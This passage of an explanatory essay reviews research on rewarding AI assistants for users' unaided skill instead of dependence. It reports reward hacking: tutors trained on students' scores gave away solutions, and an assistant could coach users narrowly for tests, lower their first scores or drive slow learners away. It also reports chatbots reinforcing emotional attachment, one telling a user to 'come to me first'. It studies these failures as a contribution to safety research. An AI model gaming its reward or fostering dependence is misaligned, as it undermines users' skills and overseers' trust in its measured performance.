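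do her accounts: 0.95(1 − λ) + 0.60λ

teach her: 0.80(1 − λ) + 0.85λ

Teaching gets more reward when λ is above 0.375. But the developer first has to measure how well she does alone, and training has to link that result to replies from months earlier.

### Rewarding later answers without help

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a weighted reward of this kind with real people. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, given details such as age, health and goals. For each question, the software chose one of four options: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. About a quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

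The researchers collected answers from 142 people who received these kinds of support more or less at random and took short tests without AI before, between and after the sets of questions. They then used Q-learning to train policies on this data. One policy earned reward only when the current answer was right (λ = 0, γ = 0). Another earned it only when the person later answered a question on the same concept correctly without help (λ = 1, γ = 0.99). They trained separate versions for people with low and high "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how willing someone is to think hard when they don't have to.

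In the first experiment, with 316 new participants, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions after using the learning policy than after using the accuracy policy. People with a high need for cognition learned about as much with either. But neither group learned detectably more than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, with 964 people and six policies, the choice of policy made no detectable difference to learning overall.

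The accuracy policy did much better at its own task, and in both experiments people who used it made more accurate decisions than people who always got a recommendation. Much of this gain came from withholding help when the AI was wrong, which was possible only because the researchers had given the software that information. Harvard's engineering school presents adaptive support as a possible answer to over-reliance and lost expertise, but the experiments give much stronger evidence for better decisions than for better skills.

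Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak. The software could check after every question whether an answer was right, but only a few test questions measured learning. The explanations also taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh one need against another. A typical session in the second experiment lasted 14 minutes, which left little time to learn. The difficulty of credit assignment, which may keep training from finding ways to make people dependent, can therefore also keep it from finding ways to teach them.

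### Tutors that give the answer away

Simulated students provide faster feedback. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor another language model through mathematics problems. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem again several times. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty if any of several AI judges rejected the conversation, for example because the tutor had revealed the solution. The size of the penalty made a large difference:

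| Penalty | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training the tutor on the student's test results tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. The student could still see the tutor's messages during the test, so telling it the answer was the easiest way to raise its score. This is a small demonstration of the fourth premise, because a reward that seemed to measure learning taught the tutor to do the student's work.

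Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their simulated student has to solve a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. Before it starts, the software replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder and leaves only the student's own messages. When the student improves, its gain is

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

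where "before" and "after" are its success rates on the new problem. A student who goes from 40 to 70 per cent therefore has a gain of 0.5. Two further checks impose a fixed penalty if the tutor says something false or hands over the solution.

The researchers expected the harder test to make the tutor give away solutions less often, but the test alone wasn't enough. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor without the two checks, it gave the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent with them. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. The student apparently did about as well after copying a solution into its own messages as after working one out. Giving the answer no longer earned extra reward, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so training did not remove it. A path-specific objective likewise doesn't penalize an assistant for continuing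 to do the café owner's accounts.

The reward also failed to teach tutors to step back as good teachers do, by giving less help as a pupil improves and setting work to do alone. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the share of moves that set independent work fell to zero after training, while requests for the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9 to 22 per cent. Each training conversation covered only one problem, and this short horizon discouraged tutors from setting independent work, which helps only over several problems.

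During training, these tutors have taught only simulated students, which cannot get bored, forget over the summer or press for the answer. The results are clearer evidence of how a reward can go wrong than of what pupils would learn. The school mathematics trial with a scaffolded tutor is still more relevant to the question, although people designed that tutor rather than training it on pupils' results.

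### Ratings given after the consequences

Exam results can't be used to judge most advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, keep human-style ratings but delay them until the rater has seen what happened. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and her prediction depends partly on what the system told her. Training can therefore reward false optimism. In "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", a language model simulates the user's decision and its outcome, and a rater sees both before giving feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by overstating how well things will turn out.

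The main test was a shopping assistant. A customer wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking. Her benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price at which she could have got the feature, divided by what she paid. The researchers trained one model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, with a language model acting as the rater in both cases. They then tested the models on 200 people:

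| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better model.

Rating an assistant in hindsight corrects for users' mistaken forecasts, but users often become dependent without having made one. If the simulation showed the café owner a year of finished accounts, she would probably be pleased with them. Her rating would count against dependence only if the simulated year included a period without the assistant. Liang and colleagues also assume that the user's preferences stay fixed. If those preferences change, a later rating has the same weakness as final reward.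 Bob, for example, would look back on his conversion to conspiracy theories and approve.

### Rewarding people's influence over what happens

A developer may not know whether a user wants skills, free evenings or something else. One response is to reward the system for increasing her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions affect what happens next. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition for a single agent:

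empowerment in state s = max I(a; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of actions, s′ is the state they lead to, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reveals about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing between action sequences. If four possible actions lead to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits, because identifying one of four states takes two yes-or-no questions. If all four lead to the same state, empowerment is 0.

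This is hard to calculate for language, so for code the researchers use a shortcut. They train an assistant on human-written programs to continue the code only while another language model gives the whole suggestion a probability above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.41, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.20, so the assistant learns to stop after three. It fills in routine code and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

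In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

Leaving decisions to people probably protects their control over a project, but not necessarily their skill, because the assistant takes over the routine work on which beginners practise. The study did not test how well anyone programmed without the assistant. Measures of empowerment also usually count what a person can achieve with the assistant present. By such a measure, an owner who can get any financial report on request is highly empowered, even if she couldn't produce one herself. To make an empowerment reward discourage dependence, a developer would have to calculate empowerment with the assistant removed.

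An assistant that increases one person's influence can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids in which an assistant moves boxes for a user while a bystander pursues her own goals. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, and compared how much empowerment the bystander had with it and with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the set-up, she had less with the trained assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids.

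In an office, for example, an assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager. It can do this without any hostile aim because its reward doesn't account for other employees' options. Yang and colleagues found that the rate of such harm to bystanders varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and that more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

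### How to measure unaided performance

The most direct way to measure what users can do alone is to take the assistant away for a while. The café owner's app might occasionally ask her to do a month's accounts alone, then have an accountant mark them. The timing has to be random and hidden from the assistant, which could otherwise learn to coach her just before the test and do everything for her the rest of the year. The developer should also test people who have cancelled, since some will have left because they had learned enough.

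A break from the assistant lets the developer measure U, a user's unaided performance, but not N, how well she would be doing if she had never had the assistant. To estimate N, the developer also needs a randomly chosen group of people who get the assistant later or not at all. Such a group is easiest to form when a product is new.

A developer could distinguish a temporary drop in performance from a lasting loss of skill by testing people on their first day without the system and again a month later, by which time some will have relearned the skill or found other help. Buçinca and colleagues tested people without AI in the same short session, so their results can't show whether people retained what they learned after the session.

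All of this produces slow and noisy data. Suppose owners' unaided accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points, and one version of the assistant leaves it 2 points higher than another does. A developer would need about 1,600 owners using each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The developer can learn almost nothing from one owner's score about which of last year's replies helped her.

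Tests that users take without the AI may therefore be more practical for choosing between finished versions of a system than for training it directly. A company that gives each version to 100,000 people would have enough data if 2 per cent of them took the test.

### Withdrawal, delegation and gaming

Taking an AI system away is harder to justify when people have nothing else. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of them through interviews and a four-week diary. Many had tried to get therapy but faced waiting lists, lost their insurance or couldn't afford it. Most had started by using chatbots for ordinary tasks and gradually turned to them for personal ones. They described being helped as well as becoming dependent, and some kept using the chatbots despite their worries.

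A random break could leave such people without support in a bad week. If the developer lets them opt out, the test loses the users most likely to be dependent. For practical skills, the developer can use a milder test that covers one task and leaves the rest of the service running. That works less well for emotional dependence, because the aim is to learn how someone copes without the chatbot. Vecchione and colleagues also point out that apparent over-reliance may reflect a lack of other care. A low unaided score could therefore result from a shortage of therapists, and only a comparison with a held-out group would show how much the chatbot had contributed.

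Many users just want the job done. An assistant rewarded only for how well users do without it would have reason to give the café owner a lesson the night before her tax deadline. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI agents partly by what people can still understand, decide and do, but accepts near-complete delegation of routine tasks that carry little risk and are easy to reverse. *Position* would let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach.

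The fairest way to set λ seems to be to let users choose between a concierge mode, with λ near 0, and a coach mode, with a higher value. However, the assistant can then influence that choice. If overall reward is higher in concierge mode, the developer would have to make sure that training doesn't reward the assistant for persuading users to choose it.

An assistant can also game a reward for independence. If the reward is based on improvement, the assistant could gain by lowering the user's first score. Macina and colleagues prevent this by measuring the student's starting ability before any conversation. With real people, an assistant could prepare them narrowly for the test, or discourage slow learners so that they leave before being tested. Counting everyone who started, including those who left, prevents the assistant from gaining by driving slow learners away.

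A subtler error is to reward the steps towards independence as though they were valuable in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, for a three-state example, that even slightly confusing the two can produce the worst possible policy. Suppose an evening of lessons is worth −1 to the café owner, and using what she has learned to put her books in order is worth 20, but the chance to do so comes only about once every hundred evenings. A sensible policy averages about 0.2 an evening. If the developer adds a bonus that raises the reward for each lesson from −1 to +1, endless lessons score 1 an evening under that reward but are still worth −1 an evening to her.

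The example depends on the final goal being rare and the intermediate step being easy to repeat. Practice fits that description fairly well, which is a reason to reward what people achieve without help rather than the number of lessons, hints or questions they go through.

### Testing a chatbot's replies

Developers can test models for signs of encouraging dependence without waiting for users to change. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a language model plays a user who grows steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. The simulated user is one of four characters, including a computer-science student and a recently widowed retiree, and starts with an ordinary request. Depending on the condition, the user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses affection, hands over decisions, or does all three, while in a control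 condition the user does none of them. Running every combination of character and condition five times on each of eight models produced 800 conversations.

AI judges scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour) on seven signals. Three signals make up the dependency score: presenting the chatbot as a substitute for other people, taking on decisions the user should make, and going along with repeated requests for reassurance. Average overall scores across all conditions were 0.14 and 0.26 for Anthropic's two models, about 0.4 for both of OpenAI's, about 0.8 for both of Google's, and 0.82 and 0.99 for xAI's. When the user escalated in all three ways, the score rose significantly for every model except Anthropic's. In one conversation about dependency, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user to "come to me first" because it was always available.

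The sizes of these differences are uncertain. The first judge, an older Claude model, gave 52 per cent of replies a 0, while the second, GPT-5.2, gave a 0 to only 9 per cent. The highest-scoring model's average was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge and 2.4 times according to the second. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, though, so favouritism by the Claude judge is unlikely to explain Anthropic's low scores. They agreed less about dependency, and their agreement on two of its three signals fell below the minimum the researchers had set for including a signal.

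Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter more than size, which would mean that developers can change the behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive because the comparison included just two models from each company.

An AI system can also score low and still make people dependent. Politely doing the café owner's accounts every Sunday, for example, crosses none of the benchmark's boundaries. The four invented characters may lack the cues that trigger targeted harm, as the standard tests did in the experiments on gameable users. The benchmark works best for detecting emotional dependence that shows in the wording of a reply.

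### Written rules and whether they carry over

Rules can cover cases that a reward misses. OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment, and Anthropic asks whether a person would endorse their reliance. These rules can affect training if people or AI judges use them to score replies. A judge can check whether a model ignored a user who said she wanted to learn, but not whether she would endorse her reliance two years later or has lost a skill.

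Few developers appear to have tested for lost skill. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents for seven major model families from 2022 to 2025 and found that deskilling and addiction received far less attention than toxicity, dangerous weapons or false information. They also searched leading AI conferences by keyword and found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. A keyword search can miss work that uses other terms, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

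Some evidence suggests that models apply what they have learned beyond the training task. Liang and colleagues found that hindsight training on shopping alone also made a model more truthful on general tests, while training on immediate ratings made it slightly worse on most of them. The tutors trained by Macina and colleagues taught better with a different simulated student and a different judge. But both cases concern related behaviour, and a model that has learned not to give away answers in mathematics may still write every message a lonely user sends to his friends.

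Explicit instructions can have a larger effect than training. On a tutoring benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 for avoiding excessive help with an ordinary prompt, and 0.97 when the prompt included the marking criteria. The 27-billion-parameter tutor's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.86. Strong models can evidently hold back when told to, but they help too much by default, and most users will never write such an instruction. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) puts the decision to withhold an answer in a separate component that is not a language model. A school could then inspect or change the rule without retraining the tutor, but someone would have to write a separate rule for each kind of task.

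A company can also easily abandon its own rules when they drive users away. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for companies to encourage people to use AI less, and argue that regulation is necessary. A law against rewarding models for return visits or session length would be easier to enforce than a law against making people dependent, because inspectors could read the reward in the training code. To be effective, it would also have to cover the product tests a company uses to choose which finished model to release.
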